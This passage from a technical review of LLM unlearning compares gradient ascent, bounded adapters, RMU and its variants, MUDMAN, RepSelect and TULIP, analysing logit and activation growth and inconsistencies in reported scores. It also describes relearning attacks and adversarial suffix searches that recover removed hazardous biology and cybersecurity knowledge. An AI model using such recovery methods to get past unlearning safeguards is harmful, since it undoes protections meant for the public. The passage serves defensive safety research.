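| GradDiff, sine | 0.943 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Entropy maximisation, ordinary LoRA | 0.786 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

Utility was lowest in the two runs whose gradients exploded and highest in the run whose gradients stayed small, as expected if growth causes collapse. The paper's training curves fit this pattern too, with utility falling for the unbounded methods and staying flat for the sine run.

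However, the table shows that similar growth can lead to different outcomes. Ordinary LoRA and FILA both reached gradient norms of about 100,000, but the LoRA model still reproduced most of the forget answers, while the FILA model could answer almost nothing. *Stable Forgetting* took its baseline scores from earlier papers, so the LoRA model that scored 0.28 may not be the one whose gradients it plotted.

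The entropy-maximising baseline, which does not bound its adapters, did nearly as well as the sine-bounded adapters. Its forget loss is bounded because entropy has a maximum, so bounding the loss can protect utility about as well as bounding the weights. A bounded loss does not guarantee forgetting, though. The inverted hinge loss, which is also bounded, kept utility at 0.51 in the same comparison, but its forget quality was $2.43 \times 10^{-17}$, effectively no better than before unlearning.

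Boundedness also fails to explain why the sine beat the other bounded functions. *Stable Forgetting* compared several ways of limiting the adapters:

| Limit on the adapters | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to between −1.5 and 1.5 | 0.018 | 0.35 |
| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 0.47 |
| Tanh | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Sine | 0.943 | 0.52 |

All four prevent unlimited growth, but only the sine achieved a forget quality above 0.05. Forget quality rose as the frequency $\omega$ went from 1 to 100 and then levelled off, even though a sine stays between −1 and 1 at every frequency. *Stable Forgetting* cites earlier work showing that a higher frequency gives the adapter matrix a higher rank. An ordinary rank-4 adapter can change a layer's output in only four directions, while a sine adapter can change it in many more. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of limiting growth from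 the effect of greater capacity, because the sine run differs from the LoRA run in both.

The tanh result is also puzzling, because the tanh bound should hardly affect training unless the adapters have a large scaling factor. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, or a few times that while gradients keep growing. At the paper's learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 steps move each entry of $A$ and $B$ by a few tenths at most. An entry of $AB^\top$ is a sum of four products of such numbers, so even 0.2 would be large, and tanh only reduces 0.2 to 0.197. The rise in utility from 0.28 to 0.49 may therefore come from some other difference between the runs. The sine does change the adapter a great deal, because it turns an entry of 0.2 into $\sin(100 \times 0.2)$, which is more than three full periods from zero.

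Clipping comes closest to isolating the effect of growth, because it limits the weights and changes little else. The clipped run had a utility of 0.35, recovering less than a third of what the ordinary LoRA run lost. *Stable Forgetting* leaves open whether an explicit penalty on weight size would do better.

Some of the paper's scores also conflict with one another:

- The text compares the sine with LoKU, a method that combines FILA with the inverted hinge loss, and gives LoKU's forget quality as $1.28 \times 10^{-4}$. The table has $1.39 \times 10^{-12}$ for the same task. The larger figure belongs to the task of forgetting 1% of the authors.
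- Tanh scores 0.342 in one table and 0.024 in another, on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold.
- The sine's headline score is 0.943, but the average over five runs with different random seeds is 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.021.
- For a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, the text reports forget quality of 0.85 to 0.92, while the table shows 0.42 to 0.48.

The sine model's average truth ratio on the forget set also seems inconsistent with its forget quality score. The average is 0.48, the same as before unlearning, while the retain-only model's is 0.63. With 400 questions, a forget quality p-value of 0.94 means the two models' cumulative distributions of truth ratios are never more than about 0.04 apart. If the ratios lie between 0 and 1, distributions that close cannot have averages 0.15 apart, so the averages and the p-value must come from different calculations. The claim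 that the sine run matched a retrained model depends on this score, but the growth curves don't.

Other runs show that gradient ascent does not always cause collapse. In the baseline scores that *Stable Forgetting* reports for full fine-tuning of Phi-1.5, the damage depended on how much the model had to forget:

| Share of authors to forget | Overlap, forget set | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.52 |
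| 5% | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A larger forget set also means more ascent steps per epoch. In the 1% run, the model had barely changed. In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), gradient ascent went further on the 1% task, reducing Llama 2 7B's overlap with the forget answers from 0.99 to 0.48 and its utility only from 0.62 to 0.60.

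Pang and colleagues also tried to stop the divergence by changing the direction of each update. They combined every forget example with several related harmless ones. They showed which mixing rate would make the update vector shortest, but in their experiments they fixed the rate before training and tested several values. On OPT-2.7B, the best rate raised forget quality from 0.054 under plain gradient ascent to 0.405, with almost no loss of utility. On Llama 2 7B, no rate improved on gradient ascent's 0.0068.

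A model can also have very large logit gaps on forget tokens without losing its general knowledge. Yin and colleagues developed Margin Calibration, a short training phase applied after unlearning. It penalises any forget token whose logit gap is smaller than in the retain-only model, and it keeps the model's answers to unrelated instructions close to the retain-only model's. Afterwards, the average gap exceeded the retain-only model's by 40 in the 3B models and by 69 in the 8B models. MMLU accuracy at those two sizes stayed within 3 percentage points of its earlier value for 11 of the 14 methods.

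The damage appeared closer to the forget set and in the smallest models. Average TOFU utility at 1B fell from 0.27 to 0.11, and three of the 1B models fell toward chance on MMLU. Pure gradient ascent, which does nothing to preserve other behaviour, produced a similar gap at 1B and a utility of zero. This suggests that collapse depends less on how large the logits become on forget text than on whether the same updates change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

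### Growth and recovery after fine-tuning

*Stable Forgetting* shows that bounded adapters can suppress the forget answers and keep the retain answers. It includes no relearning test, so it does not establish whether the knowledge would return after a few steps of ordinary training.

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 forget examples and then measured how well it answered the other forget questions. The models with the largest logit gaps recovered least easily, the opposite of what would be expected if large gaps made unlearning shallow. Before Margin Calibration, the 14 models at 1B recovered to an average overlap of 0.41 with the correct answers. After it, they recovered to only 0.18. The gradient ascent model, which had a gap of 75, reached 0.04.

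The same pattern holds among the calibrated 1B models. Five of them had a gap more than 40 above the retain-only model's, and their overlap after the attack ranged from 0.03 to 0.16. The other nine had gaps much closer to the retain-only model's, and their overlap ranged from 0.17 to 0.28. Across the models tested, less suppressed models recovered more. The rank correlation between a model's position on this scale and its recovery was 0.91 at 1B, 0.89 at 3B and 0.78 at 8B.

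This result counts against the idea that large logits make a model easy to restore, but it doesn't show that inflating them removes knowledge. A model with a larger logit gap must change more before the right answer ranks first again, so a fixed attack recovers less from it even if the knowledge is intact. Damage to a model also slows any relearning, and the gradient ascent model had no utility left. With 100 forget examples, the calibrated GradDiff model recovered to 0.22, up from 0.16 with 20.

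### Allowing only updates that shrink

A more direct test is to forbid growth and see whether unlearning becomes harder to undo. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) includes this test among hundreds of small experiments. Its hypothesis is that unlearning may hide a capability by masking it with larger signals, so the experiments tried rules intended to push training toward erasing the capability instead.

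The first rule allowed a weight update only if it made that weight smaller in magnitude. The second allowed an update only if it made activations smaller. Shrinking a weight can still increase an activation. If a neuron receives 5 through one weight and −4 through another, its total input is 1. Shrinking the second weight so that it contributes −3 obeys the first rule but doubles the total input to 2.

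They also used a selective logit loss, which lowers only the forget token's logit, whereas gradient ascent also raises the competitors' logits. This removes the incentive to boost wrong answers but doesn't limit growth, because the forget token's logit can still become a very large negative number.

The project's report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, lists both shrinking rules among the methods that were not robust, but gives no figures for them. It describes the selective logit loss as sometimes helpful and worth exploring further. Nearly all the methods the researchers tried raised the loss on the forget set, but fine-tuning usually restored the lost accuracy almost immediately.

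If inflation were the main reason unlearning is shallow, preventing it should have made unlearning last. Each shrinking rule blocked one kind of growth, but unlearning did not last under either. This evidence is limited because the experiments were small and neither rule blocks every form of inflation. A longer relearning attack would only have strengthened the negative result, since more fine-tuning gives a model more chance to recover.

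Shrinking weights alone can leave knowledge in place. Suppose one weight detects the subject of a question, a second retrieves the fact, and a third passes the fact to the output. Training can suppress the answer by shrinking the third weight to nearly zero. This obeys both rules but leaves the first two weights intact, so fine-tuning only has to repair the third.

Further unlearning would not reach those two weights either. The gradient for an early weight is the incoming activation times the gradient coming back from later layers, and a weight near zero passes almost no gradient back. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* proposes that ordinary unlearning stalls for this reason, because backpropagation no longer reaches a circuit once it is dormant. This explanation applies whether training silences the circuit by shrinking a weight or by drowning out its signal.

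Two changes made unlearning more robust in these experiments. In meta-learning, a copy of the model keeps relearning the unwanted knowledge during training, which reactivates the dormant circuits so the unlearning gradient can reach them. Disruption masking allows a weight update only when the unlearning gradient has the same sign as the gradient from retain examples. MUDMAN combines the two and outperformed TAR, the best earlier method tested, by 40%.

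The argument for selective unlearning is that ordinary unlearning damages more than the targeted fact. When the researchers trained a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris, it also forgot that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly. Much of the drop in likelihood seems to come from breaking something general, such as how the model interprets the word "capital". Fine-tuning on other facts can repair that general damage, which also restores the forgotten fact.

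*RepSelect* (2026) takes selectivity further by removing the high-variance directions from activations and gradients before computing each update. A model uses these directions for many kinds of text, so the update leaves them almost unchanged. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and WMDP's biology questions, and allowed only a very small change in the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text. The table gives the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

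| Condition | Original model | NPO | *RepSelect* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After relearning on related data | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After fine-tuning on unrelated text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After 4-bit compression | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

NPO barely lowered the answer probability within this limit, so its row is weak evidence of how quickly its forgetting would reverse. *RepSelect* did lower it, and relearning recovered less than a seventh of the drop. An attack tailored to *RepSelect*, which trained the directions the method had not changed, raised the probability only to 2.7%. *RepSelect* restricts the direction of each update but does not cap the size of weights or activations, so its durability does not come from preventing inflation.

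## How RMU enlarges activations on purpose

RMU's loss is computed on activations in an early layer and contains no probabilities. The forget text becomes less likely because the changed activations affect the layers that follow.

### The training procedure

Li and colleagues keep two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other. For a chosen layer $\ell$, the steps are:

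1. Draw $d$ random numbers between 0 and 1 and scale the resulting vector to length 1. This vector, $u$, stays the same for the whole run.
2. Run a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text through the model up to layer $\ell$.
3. At every forget token, compute the squared distance between the residual stream and $c\,u$. At every retain token, compute the squared distance between the trained copy's stream and the frozen copy's.
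4. Average each kind of distance, multiply the retain average by a weight $\alpha$, add the two, and update the MLP weights in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ to reduce the sum.

If $h$ is the trained copy's stream at layer $\ell$ and $h^0$ the frozen copy's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h - h^0\|^2 .$$

To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, Li and colleagues alternate updates on the two subjects. For Zephyr-7B they chose $c = 6.5$, $\alpha = 1200$ and $\ell = 7$, so training changes only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32.

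On a forget token, the gradient with respect to the stream $h$ is $2(h - c\,u)$, which shrinks to zero as $h$ approaches the target $c\,u$. Gradient ascent has no such end point. If training reached the target on every forget token, the tokens would all have the same vector after layer 7, and the later layers could not tell them apart.

Training can greatly lower the loss without bringing the activation all the way to $c\,u$. Suppose the original stream at a forget token has length 1 and is perpendicular to $u$, so the loss starts at $1 + c^2$. Adding $c\,u$ and changing nothing else lowers the loss to 1, which removes 96% of it when $c = 5$ but only half when $c = 1$. To remove the rest, the MLPs must also cancel the original content, which is harder because that content differs from token to token and includes what the frozen layers 1 to 4 wrote. With a large $c$, most of the loss reduction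 therefore comes from adding one shared vector. When $c = 5$, the original content survives in full but is diluted to about a fifth of the normalised vector that the next block receives.

### What each setting does

Li and colleagues wanted large norms because their experiments suggested that later layers struggle to process hazardous text when its activations in earlier layers have larger norms. They therefore applied the loss at an early layer, so that most of the network receives the disturbed activations. They searched from the third layer to the last and chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and layer 15 for Yi-34B. They found that it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and update three layers, which saves memory because training doesn't have to run the layers after that one. They updated only the MLPs because they believed these hold the model's knowledge.

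The coefficient $c$ is an absolute length, so it means little without the original activation norm. If a token's stream at layer 7 were already longer than 6.5, reaching the target would shorten it. The best values differed widely between models:

| Model | Layer $\ell$ | $c$ | $\alpha$ | Retain drift that costs as much as missing the target by $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 0.19 |
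| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 16 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 7.5 |

The last column, $c/\sqrt{\alpha}$, is how far a retain token must drift to add $c^2$ to the loss, the same amount that a forget token adds at distance $c$ from its target. This drift is 2.9% of $c$ for Zephyr, 5.3% for Yi and 2.5% for Mixtral. The balance between the forget and retain terms is thus much more similar across the three models than the raw values of $\alpha$ suggest, and in all three the loss penalizes disturbance on retain text heavily.

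The retain text is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also gathered retain texts on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. They suspected that related retain texts retaught the model the unwanted knowledge.

The entries of $u$ are all nonnegative, which biases its direction. In thousands of dimensions, $u$ almost always has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the all-ones vector, an angle of about 30 degrees. Two independent draws of $u$ have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with each other, whereas two unbiased random directions in Zephyr's 4,096 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. Repeating RMU with a new random seed therefore tests a direction close to the old one, so it provides only weak evidence that direction does not matter.

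LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would remove the bias that all these vectors share and halve the length of $u$. Zephyr uses RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so the whole vector reaches the next block.

Keeping $u$ fixed matters because the loss is a squared error. When the same input has many different targets, the output that minimizes squared error is their average. If each step used a new, unbiased random direction, the targets would average to zero and training would shrink the forget activations instead of enlarging them.

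### From CUT to RMU

The first version of the WMDP paper, from March 2024, called the method CUT. CUT added a control vector to the activations on forget text. The vector was computed as activations typical of a novice minus activations typical of an expert. This was meant to make the model process hazardous material as if it knew little about the subject.

Li and colleagues then ran further ablations and concluded that CUT worked because it increased the activation norm, whatever direction it steered in. In a revision later that spring, they replaced the control vector with a random one, scaled to the length CUT had steered toward, and renamed the method RMU. The revised paper's conclusion still uses the old name, and the two methods are easy to mix up when reading benchmark scores. These are the results on Zephyr-7B, with accuracy before and after unlearning:

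| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUT | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| RMU | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |

The rows are not directly comparable because Li and colleagues reduced the benchmark from 4,157 to 3,668 questions between versions. They report that RMU performs as well as CUT, but they give no figures for the ablation in the appendix that explains the change.

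The ablation swaps the direction but keeps the length, so it shows only that the novice direction was unnecessary. Supporting the conclusion that the length was responsible requires runs that vary $c$, such as those of Dang and colleagues.

In Yi-34B, RMU sharply increased activation norms on the forget text after about 200 training steps. Norms on the biology and computing retain texts stayed close to the frozen model's, although the loss never used those texts. RMU still damaged related knowledge, as accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in Zephyr and from 57.2% to 22.3% in Yi. Norms on the biology retain texts could not show this damage, because Li and colleagues had used keywords to filter out the topics of the biosecurity questions. Accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which RMU had not targeted, stayed at 45.8% in Zephyr.

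Li and colleagues considered whether RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes only three layers. They ran an automated search for a prompt suffix that would extract a hazardous answer, using one question per subject. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the RMU model still produced gibberish. However, when they applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget texts, its WMDP score recovered. This could mean that RMU had left the knowledge in place but prevented later layers from using the information in the residual stream, though the model may also have relearned the subject from those texts.

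### Later choices of length and direction

Adaptive RMU keeps RMU's direction and ties the target's length to the length of each forget activation. Other methods change what the target is:

| Method | What training asks of the stream on forget text | Resulting length |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Equal $c\,u$ | $c$ |
| RSV | Equal the original activation plus a random offset | Depends on the original and the offset |
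| SRMU | Equal a vector of random signs, weighted by each coordinate's importance for the forget text | Depends on $c$ and on how many coordinates matter |
| SSPU | Equal a random vector built from features unrelated to the forget topic | Fixed in advance |
| RMU-MCU | Equal $c\,u$ once the main directions of variation are left out | At most $c$ in the remaining directions |
| LUNAR | Resemble activations that lead to refusals | No separate target |
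| TULIP | Be perpendicular to the answer token's unembedding vector | Unrestricted |

RSV (random steering vector) differs from RMU by a single term, the original activation, which RSV keeps in its target. At RSV's optimum the stream still contains the whole original activation, diluted by the offset, so subtracting the offset would restore it exactly, whereas subtracting $c\,u$ at RMU's optimum would leave nothing. The two methods are easy to confuse, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, describe RMU itself as adding $c\,u$ to the frozen activation.

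Chen and colleagues' method, SRMU, first compares each coordinate's average activation on forget and retain text. In one version, a coordinate gets a high importance weight if it is active on forget text and mostly inactive on retain text. SRMU then multiplies these weights, which range from 0 to 1, by a random vector of +1s and −1s and by a coefficient. This random vector is centred on zero, unlike RMU's $u$.

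The loss for this target covers every coordinate, so training pushes unimportant coordinates toward zero instead of leaving them at their original values. In RMU, the coefficient is the target's length. Here, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the length can be anywhere from about 1 to 64 times the coefficient, depending on how many coordinates have large weights. Chen and colleagues searched the same range of coefficients for all methods to make the perturbations comparable, but equal coefficients can produce very different norms.

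On Zephyr with Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU scored 28.5% on biology and 25.8% on cybersecurity, compared with 28.8% and 28.0% for RMU, and their MMLU scores were within 0.2 points of each other. The biology test has 1,273 questions, which gives each score a sampling error of over a point, so only the cybersecurity gap could be meaningful. Chen and colleagues report a larger advantage for SRMU when the retain texts come from the same field as the forget texts, a setting in which RMU and Adaptive RMU collapsed. There, the overlap in single words between the retain and forget texts was 20.8% in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity.

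In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) keep a random vector but restrict its direction. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned directions called features, many of which match recognisable topics. Their method, SSPU, finds the features least active on the forget text, projects a random vector into the space they span, and scales it to a set length. It also penalises weight changes outside the space spanned by the features most active on the forget text. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Wang and colleagues report cybersecurity accuracy 3.22% lower than RMU's. Two details weaken the idea that this steers activations in directions unrelated to the forget text. SSPU builds the two spaces separately, so they may not be perpendicular, and the published algorithm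 draws a new random vector for every batch, which pulls the target toward an average.

RMU-MCU is designed to resist relearning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the few dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. In their linearised theory, the share recovered along a component with variance $\sigma^2$ after $T$ steps is about $1 - e^{-k\sigma^2 T}$, where $k$ is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance would need a hundred times as many steps to recover the same share.

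RMU-MCU removes the average activation's direction and the dominant components from the stream before comparing it with $c\,u$. Differentiating the loss applies this removal a second time, which takes out most of the push along the dominant components. Part of the chosen length $c$ therefore has no effect on training, and RMU-MCU enlarges activations less than $c$ suggests. Xiao and colleagues leave out the second removal and write the gradient as the difference between the reduced stream and $c\,u$. That gradient would still push along the dominant components, because $u$ extends into them.

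They tested this by unlearning all the forget data, fine-tuning the model on 80% of it, and measuring accuracy on the other 20%. The table has the WMDP cybersecurity results. CIR is a separate technique that removes dominant components from the weight gradients.

| Method | MMLU | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
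| RMU-MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU-MCU with CIR | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |

Changing only the activation target made almost no difference. RMU and RMU-MCU both regained about 90% of the lost accuracy, and both damaged general knowledge. Combined with CIR, RMU-MCU regained about 45%. The restriction on weight updates seems to have been necessary, and a better-chosen activation target helped only once that restriction was in place.

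LUNAR and TULIP do not use RMU's random vector. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes LUNAR as redirecting forget activations toward those that produce refusal-style responses, at the single layer where this works best. The model can therefore already turn LUNAR's target activations into coherent text, whereas RMU's target $c\,u$ need not resemble anything the later layers have processed before.

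TULIP targets the answer token instead of a region. Kim and colleagues first copied one hidden state from a model trained on all the TOFU authors into a retain-only model. The retain-only model predicted 61% of the forget tokens correctly by itself and 100% with the copied state, so the answer was already complete in the middle of the network. The layer where this happened varied widely between inputs, which is a problem for RMU because it uses a single fixed layer.

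For each forget token, TULIP applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to each intermediate stream and picks the earliest layer from which the answer stays top-ranked. Training then minimises the squared cosine between the normalised stream at that layer and the answer's unembedding vector. A cosine doesn't depend on length, so the loss doesn't reward a longer stream. Squaring the cosine penalises an answer score far below zero as much as one far above, so the loss is lowest when the score is zero.

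On the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors, with Llama 3.1 8B, TULIP's average forget quality was 0.72, against 0.16 for LUNAR and 0.04 for RMU. Utility, which Kim and colleagues measure as overlap with the correct answers, was 0.94 for both TULIP and RMU. On the same task with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, LUNAR scored higher than TULIP (0.37 against 0.16), though LUNAR's utility was lower. TULIP's results on the larger model still show that a method can change what the middle layers encode, and match a retain-only model better than RMU does, without setting a target for the activation norm.

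## Controlled sweeps of RMU's vector size and layer

Li and colleagues chose RMU's settings by search, which showed which settings worked but not why. Dang and colleagues varied the target length $c$ and the layer $\ell$ one at a time in Zephyr-7B and measured accuracy, activation norms and logits. They otherwise mostly followed the original method and trained for 500 steps.

### Changing the length

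Larger values of $c$ lowered WMDP accuracy faster and further, but they also caused a significant drop on MMLU. At layer 7, the cosine similarity between $u$ and the forget activations rose with $c$ and was close to 1 for most passages at the largest values of $c$.

The cosine can be near 1 even if training did not replace the original activation. Suppose training adds $c\,u$ and leaves the original activation, which has length $H$ and is perpendicular to $u$, unchanged. The cosine is then $c/\sqrt{c^2+H^2}$. For $H = 10$, it is 0.54 at $c = 6.5$ and 0.98 at $c = 50$, though the original activation is equally intact in both cases.

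The measurement also hides differences between tokens, because in the notation of Dang and colleagues the activation of a passage is the average over its tokens. If each of 100 tokens has the activation $c\,u$ plus its own vector of the same length, perpendicular to $u$ and to the other tokens' vectors, then each token has a cosine of 0.71 with $u$. Their average has a cosine of 0.995, because the tokens' own vectors mostly average out.

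### Changing the layer

With $c$ fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and was ineffective at layers 11 to 31. Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to the activation norm. In the early layers, the norm of the forget activations starts below 6.5 and grows rapidly toward that value during training. In the later layers, the norm is already above 6.5 and hardly changes, and the forget loss does not converge.

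When the target $c\,u$ is shorter than the activation, the gradient still pushes the activation toward it, but training has to do something different. If the original activation has length 20 and is perpendicular to $u$, the loss starts at about 442, and adding all of $c\,u$ removes only 42 of that. Removing the rest would require cancelling the original content, which is harder. Adding $c\,u$ would also barely dilute the original content, which would still have 95% of the normalised vector's length.

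Later layers have larger activation norms and fewer layers after them, so sweeping the layer changes both at once. Separating their effects requires a target vector whose norm grows with the activation norm.

### Adaptive RMU

Adaptive RMU sets the target's length to $\beta$ times the frozen model's activation norm on the same forget text, which changes the forget term to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\big\|h - \beta\,\|h^0\|\,u\big\|^2 .$$

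Dang and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5. One value of $\beta$ can serve every layer, whereas RMU needs a new search for $c$ at each one. The extra cost is negligible, because the frozen norms can be computed once and stored. At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, the accuracies were:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
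| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

Adaptive RMU's biology score is about one standard error below chance, so the test detects no remaining knowledge, but MMLU accuracy falls by another 1.8 points. Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by an average of 13.1% more than RMU did over layers 3 to 10, and by 15.6% more over layers 11 to 31. The gain in the later layers supports the explanation that a vector of length $c = 6.5$ was too short there.

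Length is only part of the explanation, though, because the same method with the same $\beta$ gave uneven results in three other models. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for some of the layers.

| Model | Original | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 21 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 64.8% | 26.1% | 27.4% | 41.0% | 42.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.2% | 29.3% | 64.9% | 33.7% | 69.9% | 70.4% |
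| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 26.3% | 27.6% | 42.0% | 66.3% | 66.0% |

Every model forgot when training targeted layer 7, and none forgot at layer 31, even though the target vector was always five times as long as the activation. Depth therefore matters separately from relative length. The results are also erratic from one layer to the next, so a score from any single layer is weak evidence. In Yi-6B, biology accuracy was 26.1% for layer 7, 63.3% for layer 8 and 26.2% for layer 9. In Mistral-7B, targeting layer 11 gave good forgetting but cut MMLU from 58.7% to 35.1%.

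Adaptive RMU also did badly when the forget and retain material overlapped. Dang and colleagues used it at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B to unlearn economics, law and physics. Accuracy in all three subjects fell to between 24% and 27%, but accuracy on the rest of MMLU fell from 58.9% to 39.4%. When they replaced Wikitext with the biology and cybersecurity retain sets, unlearning at 26 of the 29 layers left biology accuracy within two points of the original. Unlearning at layers 6 and 10 brought it below 30%, but MMLU accuracy fell to about the same level.

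### Longer activations, smaller logits

Dang and colleagues measured MaxLogit, the highest logit at each generated token. They gave the original and RMU versions of Zephyr-7B all 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity and had each model generate 30 tokens per question, always choosing the top-ranked token. In the RMU models, the MaxLogit distribution was narrower and its peak was lower.

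RMU thus enlarges activations inside the network while shrinking the largest logits at the output. Gu and colleagues found that gradient ascent, by contrast, gave a few tokens very large logits. RMU can have both effects because of dilution, in which adding a long vector shrinks all the logits if the unembedding matrix barely amplifies that vector.

A lower MaxLogit doesn't by itself show lower confidence, because MaxLogit also falls when all the logits shift down by the same amount, while the centred logit range doesn't. The two models also generate different text after the first few tokens, so most of the compared logits come from different contexts.

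A separate measurement of perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, supports the contrast. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B. On the WMDP forget texts, RMU multiplied perplexity by about $10^4$, Adaptive RMU by $10^5$ and gradient ascent by $10^{72}$. These factors correspond to loss increases of about 9, 12 and 166 nats per token.

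A model that spreads its probability evenly over Llama 3's vocabulary has a loss of about 11.8 nats, and any higher loss requires a logit gap. Gradient ascent's loss is so far above this level that it must have produced an average gap of at least about 150. RMU's loss, after adding the few nats that the original model already had, is close to 11.8, so it requires little or no gap.

### Testing the theory

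Dang and colleagues offer a theory of why RMU makes outputs nonsensical. It begins with the assumption that successful unlearning moves every forget token to $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small Gaussian noise with variance $\eta$ in each coordinate. Let $g$ be the computation that the later layers perform, and let $J$ be its matrix of derivatives at $c\,u$. For small noise,

$$W_U\,g(c\,u+\epsilon) \approx W_U\,g(c\,u) + W_U J \epsilon .$$

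A linear function of Gaussian noise is also Gaussian, so the logits in Proposition 1 follow a normal distribution with mean $W_U\,g(c\,u)$ and covariance $\eta\,W_U J J^\top W_U^\top$.

The result comes mostly from the assumption, because if the later layers receive nearly the same activation for every forget token, bad answers follow without any algebra. The difference $\epsilon$ is also unlikely to be pure noise, because it contains whatever remains of the original activation, including content from frozen layers. The theory thus treats the part of the activation that could still carry the knowledge as random.

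The paper next argues that a larger $c$ makes the logits more random, because the variance of $c\,u$ is $c^2$ times the variance of $u$. But that variance describes how the target differs between separate draws of $u$. RMU draws $u$ once and keeps it, so the target does not vary within any one unlearned model. At most, the argument concerns how much models trained with different random seeds would differ.

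The next block normalises its input $c\,u + \epsilon$ to length $\sqrt d$, which shrinks the effect of $\epsilon$ to about $\sqrt d\,\epsilon/c$. Doubling $c$ should therefore halve the differences between forget tokens in the block's input. This fits the narrower distribution of top logits better than the prediction of greater randomness does.

Randomness does not seem to be necessary either. In tests on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random $u$ with a vector meant to represent truthfulness. It found that RMU still unlearned, and that the models scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers.

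The paper also derives a formula for the best $c$. It begins with the change that steering causes in the later layers' output, relative to that output's original size, replaces $g$ with its linear approximation, and finds the $c$ that minimises the change. If $\hat h$ is the mean forget activation, the result is

$$c = \frac{\|J(\hat h-\epsilon)\|}{\|Ju\|}\,\cos\!\big(Ju,\,J(\hat h-\epsilon)\big).$$

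The formula doesn't identify a good setting for unlearning. If $\hat h$ is the original activation, the formula finds the length that disturbs the later layers least, while RMU is meant to disturb them. If a direction's effect on the output is orthogonal to that of the original activation, the cosine is zero and the formula gives $c = 0$, which means no steering vector. If $\hat h$ is instead the activation after training, $c$ must be chosen before the formula can be used. A linear approximation is also unreliable for a step several times as long as the activation.

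Dang and colleagues infer from this formula that $c$ and alignment with $u$ rise together. Their measurements show this trend, but the formula relates the cosine to the optimal $c$ and does not describe the effect of choosing a larger $c$. The simpler expression $c/\sqrt{c^2+H^2}$ predicts the same trend.

They acknowledge that the derivation doesn't settle which $c$ suits which layer, so they added a fixed noise vector to the mean forget activation and measured the relative change in the output of later layers. In the original Zephyr, Llama 3 and Mistral models, the change became smaller with depth, so they concluded that later layers need a stronger disturbance. This experiment supports Adaptive RMU better than the formula does.

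The same assumption underlies their explanation of RMU's resistance to adversarial prompts. An attacker searching for a harmful suffix follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt's tokens. If every prompt leads to $c\,u$, changing a token changes almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero. This explains why Li and colleagues' search found no suffix that worked, but the gradient can also be flat when the knowledge is still in the weights.

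### Length and layer on TOFU

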